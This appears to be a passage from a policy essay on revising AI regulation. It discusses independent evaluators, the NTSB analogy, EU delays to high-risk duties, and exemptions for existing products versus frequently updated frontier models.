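AI companies know more about their models than regulators do and employ many of the people who could explain them. An agency that frequently revises its rules has to keep asking these companies for help, which gives them more chances to shape the rules. Reuel and Undheim suggest paying independent experts and giving them computing power so that they can assess risks without relying on industry.

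All five programmes that McCray and colleagues identified separated the people who assessed the evidence from those who changed the rule. Air safety shows why this separation matters. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, was part of the Department of Transportation until 1975. After cargo doors on DC-10 aircraft failed in flight, critics alleged that the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House had resisted the Board's recommendations. Congress then made the Board independent. The Board can't change rules, but the authorities have carried out more than 80% of its recommendations across all forms of transport.

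Governments have only partly tried this with AI. The EU's scientific panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and the UK's AI Security Institute tests models it didn't build. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. This would give outsiders much better information, but the companies can withdraw these voluntary promises. Evaluators with a legal right to stay would be better able to report bad news.

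### When companies can't tell what the law will be

Frequent revision makes it hard for companies to plan. The EU published its delay of the high-risk duties on 24 July 2026, and the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties would have begun. Companies that had bet on a delay avoided the early spending of those that had prepared on time, and if this happens often, companies will learn to put off preparing.

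Legislators can reduce the problem by setting the timetable and procedure for revision in advance, even though they can't set the result. Reuel and Undheim recommend regular review periods, published plans and a transition in which companies may follow either the old rule or the new one. Governments have used such methods successfully under the Montreal Protocol, where companies knew the schedule of cuts years ahead and when the next assessment was due.

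The EU also protects existing products. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, the Council of the EU text lets it keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This works well for a machine that stays the same for ten years, but less well for frontier models, which companies update so often that they would repeatedly have to decide whether the latest change was significant. The exemption would also leave a dangerous model in use if the danger was discovered only after release. For frontier models, a short notice period for ordinary changes and an emergency power for serious incidents would probably be fairer than a permanent exemption.
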